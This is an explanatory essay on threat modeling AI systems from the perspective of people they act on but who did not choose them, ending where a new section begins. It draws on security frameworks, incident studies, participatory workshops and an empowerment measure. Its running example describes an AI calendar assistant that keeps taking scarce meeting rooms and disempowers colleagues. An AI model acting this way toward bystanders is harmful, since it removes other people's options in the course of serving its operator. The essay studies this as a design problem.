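# Threat modeling advanced AI from the perspective of the people it acts on

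## What a threat model is, and whose threats it usually lists

A threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause harm, how, to whom, and what anyone can do about it. Security engineers usually write one while a product is in development, when it is easy to change. The practice comes from software companies, and most threat models list the dangers that matter to the people who build or own the system.

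AI systems also act on people who had no part in building or choosing them. A camera network matches the face of someone crossing a square, a program ranks a job application, and a scammer uses a cloned voice to call a grandfather and ask for bail money. People have long protected themselves from unwanted attention by hiding, moving away, keeping quiet or refusing to cooperate. A builder's threat model rarely covers whether these methods still work against advanced AI.

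*Who Are “We”?*, by the security engineer Adam Shostack, distinguishes two senses of "threat model" by the length of the answer to the question "What's your threat model?" In the older sense, a few words are enough, such as "a network attacker", meaning someone who can read and alter messages in transit but cannot get into the computers at either end. In the later sense, which engineers at Microsoft were using by 1999, the answer is a longer model of threats, made up of diagrams of a system, a list of the harms that might come to it, and tables that pair each harm with a remedy.

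### Four questions and two checklists

Most industry methods now rest on four questions that Shostack developed between 2006 and 2014. A smart lock, which opens a front door from a phone, is a good example, and *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence* (Slupska and Tanczer, 2021) works through a hypothetical one in detail. A team first asks "What are we working on?" and draws the parts: the lock, the app, the company's servers and the messages that pass between them. It then asks "What can go wrong?" and lists every failure it can think of. For each failure, it asks "What are we going to do about it?" The team can reduce the danger, shift its cost to someone else, such as an insurer, or accept it because the fix would cost more than the likely loss. Finally, it asks "Did we do a good job?" and checks its list against the finished product and any break-ins that customers report.

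The second question has no natural end, so engineers work from checklists. STRIDE, a widely used one for security, takes its name from the initials of six kinds of threat:

- spoofing: a stranger's phone passes for the owner's
- tampering: someone alters the unlock command on its way to the door
- repudiation: a user denies having opened the door, and no record can settle the matter
- information disclosure: the log of entries leaks
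- denial of service: the lock stops responding
- elevation of privilege: a guest gains the owner's powers

LINDDUN, developed by researchers at KU Leuven, does the same for privacy. The name stands for linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance. For the lock, linking means joining entries from different days into a routine, and identifying means putting a name to that routine. Detecting means working out that somebody is at home without reading any of the data. Unawareness means a resident does not know the log exists, and non-compliance means a company breaks data protection law. LINDDUN differs most from STRIDE on non-repudiation, because a company wants proof of who opened the door and a person may need to be able to deny it. LINDDUN therefore covers threats to the people whose data a system holds, but it is still a tool for the system's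 designers.

### Who "we" are

Shostack first wrote his questions with "you". Slupska and Tanczer, who use that version, specify that "you" is the tech vendor. Shostack later changed the word to "we" because it sounded more collaborative. Microsoft was paying for the work to improve its own products, so "we" meant the team, the division and the company. The methods suited people who had technical training, could read the source code or ask the colleague who wrote it, and needed something they could learn in an hour or two. A tenant whose landlord has just fitted an electronic lock has no such training or access. Shostack now writes that the choice of "we" ignored power dynamics, and that he regrets implying that threat modeling techniques are universal.

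He is blunter in *Threat Model Thursday*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, where he says that ordinary people do not "work on" technology but are trying to live their lives. He writes of door locks in apartment buildings, card readers on buses and cameras on telephone poles, "That's technology working on us, not us working on technology." *Who Are “We”?* offers outsiders a parallel set of questions, with some places to start.

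| Builder's question | Outsider's question | Where an outsider can start |
|---|---|---|
| What are we working on? | What have they delivered? | Try it without a connection, an account or a working email address; read the privacy policy |
| What can go wrong? | How will it hurt us? | Find out what it learns, where that information goes, and whether an update can change what it does |
| What are we going to do about it? | Can we protect ourselves? | Look for ways to modify it, as people do when they install an ad blocker |
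| Did we do a good job? | Should we even use it? | Weigh doing without it |

Shostack notes that these starting points still need testing with people of little technical skill. A deeper problem is that the last question, "Should we even use it?", doesn't help people who have no choice. He observes that "customer" and "user" are too narrow as terms because organizations often impose systems on people, such as résumé scanners, traffic cameras and border security. A driver cannot decline the camera above a junction, and a job applicant may never learn that a scanner read their résumé. The first question is also harder to answer, since nobody can try out a traffic camera. That leaves the questions of how the system will hurt people and whether they can protect themselves. The new set also drops the builder's final check on the quality of the work. Outsiders need that check at least as much as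 builders do, because a protection that has stopped working unnoticed is worse than none if people go on trusting it.

Other questions don't assume that the person has a choice. In *Threat Modeling for Intimate Partner Abuse*, Galperin, of the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asks what the person wants to protect, from whom, how likely they are to need to protect it, how bad failure would be, and how much trouble they will take to prevent it. These questions apply even to someone who isn't a customer, but they require knowledge of the person, which takes a lot of work to gather. Shostack recounts in *Threat Modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that he and others once built a privacy threat model around the residents of Seattle instead of around a product. They catalogued how systems collect data on residents but did not get as far as what could go wrong. He explains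 that victims of partner violence and immigrants run different risks, and that examining any one such group could take as much effort as modeling a whole product.

### When the abuser holds the password

The lock that Slupska and Tanczer analyze has two kinds of account. An Owner can read the log of who came and went, invite new users and remove existing ones. A Guest can only lock and unlock the door. Like most digital products, the lock treats anyone with the right password as a legitimate user. In the usual threat model, the attackers are strangers who don't have the password.

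An abusive partner often has the password to the smart lock, perhaps because he bought and installed it, or because he guessed or demanded the login. He can then delete his partner's account and shut her out of her home, see exactly when she leaves and returns, or unlock the door just before she arrives so that she begins to doubt the lock or herself. All of this uses the lock's ordinary functions, and no security rule stops him. Slupska and Tanczer call such a person a "UI-bound adversary", a term from Freed and colleagues for an attacker who uses only the buttons and menus that every user sees.

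Making the victim the Owner does not solve the problem, because revoking the abuser's account, which an engineer would record as a remedy, can put her in new danger. Shostack, retelling the case, points out that the abuser may get a notification when she changes his access. Slupska and Tanczer warn that removing him can set off further violence.

In a review of 40 papers on smart-home security, Slupska found only one that explicitly addressed partner violence, and it dismissed the risk. *Threat Me Right* (2025) argues more generally that existing tools cover threats to systems but miss people who use technology as intended to hurt someone. *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* (2026) describes the same omission for connected medical devices, where researchers tend to picture a criminal gang attacking healthcare infrastructure and overlook the partner at home. On the Shostack + Friends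 Blog, Shostack has called for answers to "what can go wrong" that go beyond STRIDE.

The builder's four questions worked well enough once Slupska and Tanczer named the abuser as the attacker. They found five ways he could gain access and eight forms of abuse. The method's weakness was mostly in who engineers imagine when they list threats. But the woman in the house can use the remedies Slupska and Tanczer propose, all nineteen of them, only if the manufacturer provides them. These include equal rights for all account holders, logs that nobody can alter, and a reset that sends every user a final message. Slupska and Tanczer concede that an abuser could use some of them for his own ends.

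They are just as critical of the opposite approach, giving victims a guide and leaving them to protect themselves. That shifts the work onto people who are already stressed and short of time and money, and it encourages others to blame them when it fails. The same objection applies to any study of how people protect themselves, because showing that someone could have avoided a harm does not show that they were responsible for avoiding it.

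### Affected persons and what they do

An affected person is someone an AI system acts on who neither runs it nor chose to use it. The operator is the person or organization that runs the system or sends an agent to act on their behalf. A woman whose partner chose and controls the lock on her home is in the same position as an affected person, even though the lock needs no AI.

People count as affected when someone else chose to use the system, whether or not they interact with it themselves. Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024), in *Not My Voice!*, list several ways a speech generator can harm people: taking their voice, attributing to them words they never said, deceiving them when they hear it, harming them though they never encounter it, or leaving out people who speak as they do. A father who answers the phone and hears his daughter's cloned voice is interacting with the system,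 but he is still an affected person because someone else decided to use it on him.

Two kinds of AI are especially relevant here. A language model is an AI model trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. It can also summarize, compare and sort what others have written. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as browsing, messaging or editing files, with little step-by-step supervision. Many agents are built around a language model.

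A protective behavior is something a person does to avoid or reduce harm. Four are old and familiar:

- Hiding: a man with debts asks for advice on a forum under an invented name.
- Moving: a woman walks home by another street because a shop on the usual one has put up a camera.
- Staying silent: an employee leaves a joke about the boss out of the group chat, not knowing who reads it.
- Opting out: a patient signs a form that refuses the use of her records for research.

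Hanging up on a call from the bank and ringing back on the number printed on the card is also a defense, because it checks the caller's identity. Each of these defenses depends on some limit on the other side. The invented name, for instance, protects the man with debts only while nobody can or will connect his posts to the rest of his life.

### How often the harm falls on non-users

Incident databases, which collect public reports of AI systems causing harm, give a rough idea of who gets hurt. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 generative AI incidents from two of these databases. Two researchers classified the incidents by hand, recording who was harmed, how, and what had gone wrong. Most incidents harmed people or groups who had not directly or intentionally interacted with the system. The most common category was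 harm to autonomy, chiefly impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness. It was recorded 178 times, and in all but one case it affected a person or organization other than the system's user.

The causes also differed between the two groups. People outside the system were harmed mainly by malicious use, which occurred in 198 of the 499 incidents, and by use that was undisclosed or unwelcome. Users were harmed most often by hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. Li and colleagues infer that tests of what a model can do mostly protect its users, and that protecting everyone else requires attention to how people use it. Some incidents hurt both groups. In *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li and Bickersteth cite a Colorado attorney who filed a motion containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The motion failed and the attorney faced legal repercussions,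 but Li and Bickersteth count the client as harmed too.

Counts of who is harmed differ. Velázquez and colleagues examined 639 incidents in 2024, covering AI of all kinds, and found that the vast majority harmed the person directly interacting with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which makes it easy for one person to make something that hurts another. That is plausible, but the methods also differed, since Velázquez and colleagues used language models to sort the incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) falls between the two. It analyzed 962 incidents of all kinds and found harm to the public in 39%, to users in 35% and to vulnerable individuals in 34%, with some incidents in more than one group. It uses "the public" to mean people harmed in ordinary civic life that they cannot opt out of, such as walking down a street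 or crossing a border. Non-users therefore make up a large share of the victims in two of the three counts, and probably the larger share for generative AI.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which compares incidents with company filings, cites the study of 499 incidents as evidence that the victims are often third parties, groups or society. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents up to September 2026 and classed 3,828 (43%) as the work of malicious actors or misuse. In 1,706 of those 3,828, they could not identify any organization that had provided or deployed the system, so the victim has nobody obvious to complain to. They call those harmed "AI subjects", a broader term than "affected persons" because it includes users.

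None of these figures measures how common such harm is. The databases depend heavily on news coverage, which favors deepfakes and other startling events, and much of it is in English. Reporting forms could improve the counts. For example, a form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has separate boxes for the number of users and non-users affected. Even a perfect form would miss some harms, because the databases record single events. An employee who stops speaking freely, or a woman who takes the long way home every night, produces no event to report. Finding such harms requires asking the people concerned, which is how human-centered threat modeling begins.

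## Choosing whose position to analyse, and learning it from them

Human-centered threat modeling starts from how people perceive and respond to risks to themselves, not from a system's design. The analyst must first decide whose risks to study, because two people can need opposite things from the same product. Matthews, Bursztein and colleagues give an example from their work at Google in *Supporting the Digital Safety of At-Risk Users*. A woman whose partner monitors her browsing may need to delete single entries from her history, since an empty history would give her away, while an activist facing detention may need to wipe everything at once.

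### A person, a household or a group

One person's account is the most exact, and it suits an adviser who is helping a particular victim of abuse, but it may not hold for anyone else. Treating a household as the unit, which seems natural for devices in the home, hides conflicts between the people who live there, as the case of the smart lock showed. A household can also be too small a unit. He, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK who worked around their employers' AI cameras and smart speakers and also had smart devices in their own homes. The workers carried skills and expectations from one home to the other, and a worker's profile could remain in an employer's system after the job ended. Employment agencies, which a threat model of the employer's house alone would have missed, added to the problem by using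 vague contracts and often handling disputes in the employer's favor.

Researchers usually study groups, because the findings can help many people at once, but they risk thinking first of people like themselves. *Extending the Heilmeier Catechism to Evaluate Security and Privacy Systems* (Butler, Hugenberg and colleagues, 2025) builds on questions that George Heilmeier, a director of the American defense research agency DARPA, wrote in the 1970s for judging research proposals. Engineers often read his question "What are the risks?" as asking about risks to the project or its main users. Butler and colleagues add the question "Who is left out?" and suggest first asking who is included.

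*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), by Warford, Matthews and colleagues, offers a more systematic aid. It reviews 95 papers on people at higher risk of digital attack, or of unusual harm from one, and identifies ten risk factors. The table gives an example of each, mostly from this review and from work by Butler, Matthews and colleagues.

| Where the factor lies | Risk factor | Example |
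|---|---|---|
| Society | Legal or political situation | In 2019 the Sudanese government shut off mobile data to hamper activists |
| Society | Marginalization | An attacker threatens to reveal that someone is transgender |
| Society | Social expectations and norms | Families in South Asia expect women to share their devices |
| Relationships | Relationship with the attacker | A partner demands access to a woman's phone |
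| Relationships | Reliance on a third party | Cybercafé customers in Kenya let people they only partly trust manage their accounts |
| Relationships | Access to other people at risk | A caseworker keeps records on refugees |
| Personal circumstances | Prominence | A post goes viral and its writer faces harassment |
| Personal circumstances | Lack of time or money | Emergency room staff have no time to deal with a security problem |
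| Personal circumstances | Unmet accessibility needs | Early CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that tell people from programs, shut out people with poor sight |
| Personal circumstances | Access to a sensitive resource | The Red Cross holds information that armed groups could use |

Warford and colleagues wrote about users, but most of these factors describe a person's circumstances and apply equally to someone who never uses the system. Several factors can also affect the same person. A migrant domestic worker, for example, may depend on one employer for both income and housing, speak little of the local language and fear retaliation if she complains. The position of someone affected by several factors is a sensible default for an analysis, since harm there is likely to be worst.

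All 95 papers behind the list predate ChatGPT, and Warford and colleagues acknowledge that the research focuses heavily on Western, especially American, populations. People also move between categories. Matthews and colleagues point out that a happy relationship can turn abusive or a person can lose a job, and that people may not notice their risk has changed until someone attacks them.

### What to find out

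Usman and Zappala, in *SoK*, a different review with the same short title, examined 78 papers in which researchers had asked people about threats to their security and privacy. They sorted what the researchers covered into four components. He and colleagues used all four in their study of domestic workers, which shows what each one holds:

- Context is the person's situation, including risk factors, culture and familiarity with technology. The domestic worker is in the house as an employee and has little say over where the cameras go.
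- Threats are what the person fears or has already suffered, who might cause it, and how likely and how serious the person thinks it is. The worker may fear software that draws conclusions from her behavior, and both employer and agency count as possible sources of harm.
- Protective strategies are what the person does before or after a harm, where they look for advice, and what it costs them. The worker may negotiate with her employer over the use of a camera.
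- Reflection is the person's own judgment of what works, what gets in the way and what ought to change. He and colleagues asked workers what advice they would give their peers and how they would design shared control of a device.

Usman and Zappala do not expect anyone to work through these in order, because people jump between them when they talk. They also recommend matching each defense to the threat it is meant to counter, because otherwise a person's precautions can look random or even contradictory.

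Most researchers cover less, and what they call a threat model is usually a list of dangers. Researchers said they were identifying a threat model in only 22 of the 78 papers that Usman and Zappala reviewed. All 22 models included threats and 13 included adversaries, but only 5 included defenses, and only 1 covered whether the defenses work. In 11 other papers, researchers discussed defenses but kept them outside the model. Usman and Zappala excluded papers that dealt only with defenses, so researchers may study defenses more than these counts suggest.

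For an affected person, such a list leaves out the most important thing, which is whether their way of protecting themselves works. Suppose residents fear a city's new camera network and have started walking home by side streets. A model that records only the fear looks the same whether the side streets are free of cameras or full of them. A company can leave checking its response until later, because it controls the product and will test its own fix, as Shostack's fourth question requires, but nobody will check the side streets for cameras unless the analyst does.

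Even the full framework does not assess whether people's strategies work, because Usman and Zappala define efficacy as how effective people *perceive* their strategies to be. They cite a study by Guberek and colleagues of undocumented immigrants, many of whom felt resigned because they believed the authorities already knew a great deal about them whatever technology they used. This made them less likely to take technical precautions. Interviews can establish that people hold this belief and that it changes what they do, but not whether it is true.

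### Ways of asking

Most of the 78 studies relied on interviews, usually with direct questions about threats and precautions. Interviews suit subjects that people will not discuss in front of others, and they let the analyst follow up on unexpected answers. But they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Children may lack the words for security and privacy, so researchers ask them about these topics indirectly.

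A diary can record small events that people would forget before an interview. Usman and Zappala describe a study by Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub in which people kept a diary of how they used smart speakers and then discussed it with the researchers. The method would suit gradual effects, such as the remarks an employee decides not to make in a monitored group chat. But keeping a diary takes sustained effort, and a written record of someone's fears is dangerous if they live with an abuser.

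Participatory threat modeling brings affected people together and treats them as partners in the research. For *Participatory Threat Modelling*, Slupska, Dawson Duckworth and colleagues (2021) held eight workshops with about 90 people in total. Participants first discussed what they wanted to protect online and what made them feel threatened. The organizers then helped them make practical changes to their own security, and each workshop ended with a general discussion. Participants could type their answers anonymously onto a shared screen, where others could react.

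Workshop participants raised threats that security experts seldom list. Many worried more about their reputation than about conventional attacks, and one said that public shaming frightened them more than theft. A trans participant lived in a country that did not allow them to change their legal name, and because their bank used that name, every transaction risked exposing them as trans. Slupska and colleagues acknowledge that participants did not help design the format, that a single session gave many of them too little time to both identify threats and address them, and that most came from fairly privileged educational backgrounds.

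In a follow-up that dealt with the last of these problems, *They Look at Vulnerability and Use That to Abuse You*, Słupska, Cho and colleagues (2022) ran five workshops with 32 migrant domestic workers in the UK. Their co-authors included members of Voice of Domestic Workers and Migrants Organise. The workers named government surveillance as the main threat, followed by scams and harassment, then monitoring by employers. A study by He and colleagues also recruited domestic workers but asked about particular AI devices, and employers and agencies dominated the resulting threat model. The two results are compatible because the questions differed, but they show how much starting from a device shapes an analyst's threat model.

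Workshops work best when people share a situation and can speak safely in front of one another. *Create an environment that protects women, rather than selling anxiety!* (2026) describes recent workshops with young Chinese women who live alone. Workshops are a poor choice when participants may be each other's adversaries, as members of one household can be. Any direct method can also make survivors relive what happened to them, and Matthews and colleagues advise weighing that risk before inviting them.

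### What practitioners report

Published papers rarely describe how researchers got people to talk. Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025), in *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, asked 23 researchers in North America and Europe about this. One had asked participants "What does privacy mean to you?" after they had spent half an hour describing how they protected theirs, and they had almost nothing to say. Questions about specific problems in their community and how they responded got much richer answers. Other researchers ask about uncomfortable situations or bad experiences, or start with people's precautions and work back to the fears behind them.

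The researchers consider groundwork, the time spent getting to know a community or a technology, very important. Some attend events or run workshops long before they collect data. Others buy the devices and test them, because published information is often out of date or superficial. Groundwork continues throughout a study, since people's concerns and the technology both change.

When researchers cannot reach the people they want to study, they sometimes interview proxies, such as case managers in place of migrants, or parents and teachers in place of children. This can spare vulnerable people a distressing interview. But a proxy may be someone those people are hiding something from, and a teenager's account of monitoring software would probably differ from a parent's. Community organizations can help researchers find participants, but one researcher felt that an organization that had helped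 with recruitment hoped for particular results in return.

Some of the 23 had no more advice to give. One described fabricated sexual images, which anyone can now make with AI from ordinary photographs. The traditional advice not to share intimate pictures does little to help a woman who never took any.

### Threats that people do not notice

The framework's main weakness is that it covers only threats that people perceive. Usman and Zappala excluded studies of threats that people do not perceive, and threat models that researchers designed without consulting the community. These exclusions keep experts from telling people what to fear, but much of what an AI system does to people is invisible to them. For instance, a shopper who notices a camera can't tell whether it only records or also recognizes faces.

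The problem predates recent AI. One of the 23 researchers had met people who used smart TVs every day without realizing that the sets were online or could collect data about them. They could not name the threat unless the researcher mentioned it, which risked suggesting the answer. Researchers also struggle when a company does not disclose how it handles data.

A technical briefing is the most direct remedy. Interviewers in a study by He and colleagues used a light version. Because workers differed in what they understood by "AI", the interviewers asked about capabilities instead, such as whether a camera could tell people apart or detect crying. Workers learn even from these questions that such cameras exist. A fuller briefing gives people more to react to, but makes it harder to know whether a fear is theirs or the briefer's. It can also leave them anxious about something they can't prevent.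 One researcher told Usman and colleagues that choosing between informing people and leaving them unaware was a real moral dilemma. An analyst can limit the bias by asking open questions before the briefing and recording those answers separately from the ones given after it.

Incident records don't lead people towards particular answers, because they describe harm that has already happened, including harm the victims did not expect. But they have the same gaps in coverage as the databases they come from, and they arrive too late for a new kind of system. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali note in *ECHO* that methods based on incidents or finished designs need a system that has already taken shape, when fundamental changes are harder to make.

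ECHO, their alternative, uses a language model to help list who might suffer and how. Tantalaki and colleagues gave GPT-4 a worked example about loan applications and asked it to suggest people and organizations with a stake in two other uses of AI, diagnosing disease and hiring. They cut its long list to four for each use. For diagnosis, these were the patient, marginalized groups of patients, the developer and the healthcare institution. GPT-4 then helped write 40 short scenarios in which a biased system affects one of the four. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, 251 students each read two scenarios and chose up to two harms per scenario from a fixed list. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

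The results are plausible where the students could draw on common experience. The students mostly expected harm to patients' health and well-being and lost opportunities for job applicants. The fixed list of harms suited other cases poorly. For four of the five kinds of bias, the most common choice for the healthcare institution was also "diminished health and well-being", which Tantalaki and colleagues interpret as damage to its reputation. Some students chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios without violence.

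Tantalaki and colleagues concede that students cannot replace people with direct experience of the roles, although some students will have been patients or applicants themselves. The shortlist is also a problem because half of its places went to those who build or run the system and none to a patient's family. ECHO is more useful for deciding whom to approach than for finding out what they would say. GPT-4's initial long list may help more with that decision than the four names kept from it.

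None of these remedies replaces the others. Usman and colleagues conclude that researchers should combine participants' knowledge of their own lives with expert knowledge of risks they may not be aware of. For an AI system, that means recording which threats came from the people concerned and which came from an expert, an incident or a language model.

### Signs that this step has gone wrong

The clearest sign is a persona the developer invented. A team describes a typical resident, gives her a name and a job, and decides for itself what she fears. Matthews and colleagues warn that even the "general user" may not exist. The idea tends to reflect the assumptions of the people who hold it, for instance that everyone has reliable internet access and devices they can trust. Having a language model play the resident doesn't solve this, because real residents still have no chance to object.

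Interviews with real people can fail too. If interviewees describe their fears in nearly the same order and wording as the briefing, they are probably repeating it. If every account of a group comes from its caseworkers or employers, the analysis reflects their position instead of the group's. A list of threats that the team could have written before meeting anyone is also a bad sign. Butler and colleagues describe researchers who include people only to tick a box, or who invite someone to collaborate because they need a translator. These practices add to the burden on the people the research is supposed to help.

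The last sign is a list of fears with no precautions recorded beside them. People who feel threatened have nearly always tried to protect themselves, or decided not to and can say why. If the notes include no precautions, the analyst probably didn't ask about them, and there is nothing yet to test against the system.

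## Testing whether a protective behavior is still available

After recording how people protect themselves, an analyst has to test each precaution against the system in question. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case. An AI assistant that runs a manager's calendar keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms and popular times. This makes it harder for other people in the office to arrange their own work, though nobody means them any harm.

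Suppose one of them, a team leader who needs a room every week, protects herself by booking as soon as the calendar opens. She is an affected person, the manager is the operator, and booking early is her protective behavior.

### The seven questions

For each behavior, the analyst asks:

1. Does the person know of it? The team leader knows how to book a room, but she may not know that a program is competing with her for it.
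2. Do the rules permit it? A law, a contract or a house rule can forbid a precaution. An office might bar staff from booking more than a week ahead.
3. What does it cost? The cost includes time, money, trouble and anything the person gives up, and it varies from person to person.
4. Does it work against this system? A precaution that was good enough against a busy manager may fail against software.
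5. Does using it draw attention? Colleagues may notice someone who always books the moment the calendar opens.
6. Does it depend on others? The team leader's booking is worth nothing if colleagues ignore it.
7. Does it cover data that the operator already holds? A precaution that someone takes today may leave years of older records untouched.

A behavior is available if the person knows of it, is allowed to use it and can bear the burden of using it, and if it works. Failing any one of these conditions makes it unavailable, so adding the answers up into a score would be a mistake. The answers about attention, other people and old data can also overturn a good result. If booking early works but antagonizes the manager, the team leader may not be able to keep doing it for long.

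The answers come from different sources. Only the person can say what she knows and what she gives up to take a precaution. The rules are in contracts, laws and office policies. Somebody has to try the behavior against the system to find out whether it works. If nobody can test it, the analyst should write "unknown" instead of leaving a blank that a reader could take for a yes.

### Where the questions come from

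The seven questions are a new combination, and nobody has validated them as a set. They are based mainly on a framework for explaining why people ignore security advice and on psychological research into how people judge their own defenses.

The framework comes from Das, Faklaris and colleagues (2022), in *The Security & Privacy Acceptance Framework (SPAF)*. They reviewed research on why so few people do what security experts recommend. By early 2018, for instance, fewer than 10% of Google account holders had turned on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. Das and colleagues identify three barriers:

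- Awareness: people may not know about the threat or the remedy.
- Motivation: people may not want to act, because the cost seems high for an uncertain benefit, because they cannot try the remedy out first, because it gets in the way of what they are doing, or because others will think them paranoid.
- Ability: people may not manage to carry out what they intend, or may be unable to tell whether it worked.

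Telling whether a protection worked is especially hard with AI. Das and colleagues cite tools that alter photographs so that face recognition fails on them. Developers of face recognition respond with countermeasures, and even experts struggle to say how well such a tool protects someone, for how long and against whom. An answer to the fourth question therefore needs a date and, if possible, the version of the system.

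The psychological research concerns coping appraisal, a part of protection motivation theory, which Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975 and revised in 1983. Newcastle University's *Protection Motivation Theory* explains that people who face a threat make two kinds of judgment. In threat appraisal, they judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. In coping appraisal, they judge whether a precaution would work (response efficacy), whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy) and how much they would have to give up to do so (response cost).

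In Rogers's first version of protection motivation theory, the factors multiply, so a zero on any one leaves a person with no motivation. The revision added self-efficacy and response cost and dropped the multiplication, which lets researchers test each factor separately. The test for availability is closer to the first version because a single failure makes a precaution unavailable, but it concerns whether people can use the precaution rather than their motivation to use it.

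There is some evidence that coping appraisal deserves attention. In *Using protection motivation theory in the design of nudges*, Van Bavel, Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues ran an online experiment with 2,024 internet users in five European countries. Some saw a message about how to reduce their risk, and others saw a warning about what could happen if they didn't. Both messages led to more secure behavior, but the coping advice had a significantly larger effect.

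The judgments that matter most seem to depend on the precaution. Newcastle University cites a study of anti-spyware software in which every factor except self-efficacy predicted whether people intended to adopt it. In a study of backing up data, self-efficacy and response efficacy were the only factors with a direct effect. Another study found that the theory's five main factors explained 11% of the variation in people's intentions. The theory is more useful for deciding what to ask people than for predicting what they will do.

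Both sources need adapting for affected persons. Response efficacy, like efficacy in Usman and Zappala's framework, is only what people believe about a precaution. The resignation found among undocumented immigrants is also widespread. Das and colleagues cite a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which over 80% of American adults felt they had little or no control over the data that companies and the government collected about them. The fourth question is therefore what happens when someone tries the behavior.

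Das and colleagues also wrote for people who use a product, and they often assume that its provider can be trusted. They accept that individuals find it harder to protect themselves against institutions, and suggest that regulation may work better there. For an affected person, the operator is often the threat, and it can write the rules and keep the records. The list therefore includes permission and existing data, which are not among the factors in the framework or the theory.

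The barriers may also be hard to tell apart in an interview. Faklaris and colleagues wrote survey items to measure awareness, motivation and ability, but the items turned out to measure a single attitude. Someone who thinks a precaution is useless may well also call it too much trouble, so an analyst should ask for specifics, such as how many minutes it took last week.

### With the system and without it

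The analyst answers the questions twice, with and without the AI system in place, because a protection that fails today may have already been failing before the system was introduced. In that case, removing the system would not restore the protection.

*Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More!* (2023) sets a precedent for this comparison. It examined 321 incidents in which AI products put people's privacy at risk, and compared them with a list of privacy harms that the legal scholar Daniel Solove published in 2006. It counted AI as creating a risk if the risk depended on AI's capabilities or requirements, as deepfake pornography does, and as exacerbating a risk if AI was not the root cause but increased the risk's scale, scope, frequency or intensity. AI created or exacerbated the risk in 298 incidents (92.8%). In the other 23, AI was involved but did not meaningfully change the risk,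 which an analyst who looked only at the AI system would have missed. The percentage is a poor guide to privacy harm in general, because the paper excluded incidents that did not involve AI.

"Without the system" can mean several things. AI developers face the same ambiguity when they assess marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to a baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. If developers update the baseline with every release, each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and finds that developers variously compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model or a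 competitor's. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

For an affected person, the safest baseline is a fixed, dated one from before the system arrived. A comparison with last year's version can go in a third column. The baseline should remove only the AI, so in the office example the manager would still be there and still want rooms.

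The table gives the answers for the team leader's habit of booking early. The details are invented.

| Question | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Does she know of it? | Yes | Yes, but she doesn't know that a program is booking against her |
| Do the rules permit it? | Yes | Yes |
| What does it cost? | Two minutes a week | She has to be at her screen when the calendar opens, and check later for cancellations |
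| Does it work? | Usually, because the manager books by hand and often late | Rarely, because the assistant books within seconds |
| Does it draw attention? | No | Somewhat, because she seems to be competing with the manager |
| Does it depend on others? | On colleagues, who must leave her booking alone | Also on the manager, who alone can change the assistant's settings |
| Does it cover data the operator already holds? | Hardly an issue, since nobody studies old calendars | No, because past calendars show when she tends to give way |

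Booking early was available to her only until the assistant arrived. The rules have not changed and she still knows how to book, so training or a reminder of office policy would not help. She has lost the advantage of the manager's slowness, which nobody had thought of as a protection. Complaining to the manager and holding her meetings in a café are different behaviors, and each needs its own table in the analysis.

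### Measuring what a person can still bring about

Yang and colleagues make the same comparison mathematically, using a measure called empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. Empowerment measures this readiness, in bits, as how much an agent's actions can influence what it later perceives. An agent with zero empowerment cannot affect anything it perceives. The calculation doesn't require knowing the agent's goals, which is useful here because an assistant rarely knows what bystanders want.

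Yang and colleagues calculate the mutual information between a bystander's next few actions and the state of the world after them. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(actions; outcome) = H(outcome) − H(outcome | actions)

H is uncertainty in bits. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. If chance plays no part, this term is zero, leaving only the uncertainty about the outcome.

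Suppose the team leader is equally likely to ask for a room on Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, and without the assistant she always gets the day she asks for. Four equally likely outcomes give log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The assistant then takes the rooms from Monday to Wednesday, and the booking system moves any request for those days to Friday at five o'clock. Three of her four choices now end the same way. She gets Friday with probability 0.75 and Thursday with probability 0.25, which gives

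−(0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25) ≈ 0.81 bits

She has lost about 1.19 bits, although she can still press all four buttons.

Salge and colleagues define empowerment slightly differently, as the highest value that any way of choosing could achieve. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that when chance plays no part, this is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. The team leader has two possible outcomes left, so she would score 1 bit. Yang and colleagues use the value for the way the person actually chooses, which they call effective empowerment. An analyst can use either, but must use the same one on both sides of the comparison.

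The example also shows how comparing each release only with what came just before it can hide a loss. Suppose the assistant arrives in three versions. The first makes two of her choices lead to the same outcome and leaves 1.5 bits, the second does this to three choices and leaves 0.81, and the third sends every request to Friday and leaves none. Each release removes between 0.5 and 0.81 bits, but together they remove all 2 bits she had before the assistant arrived.

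### When helping one person disempowers another

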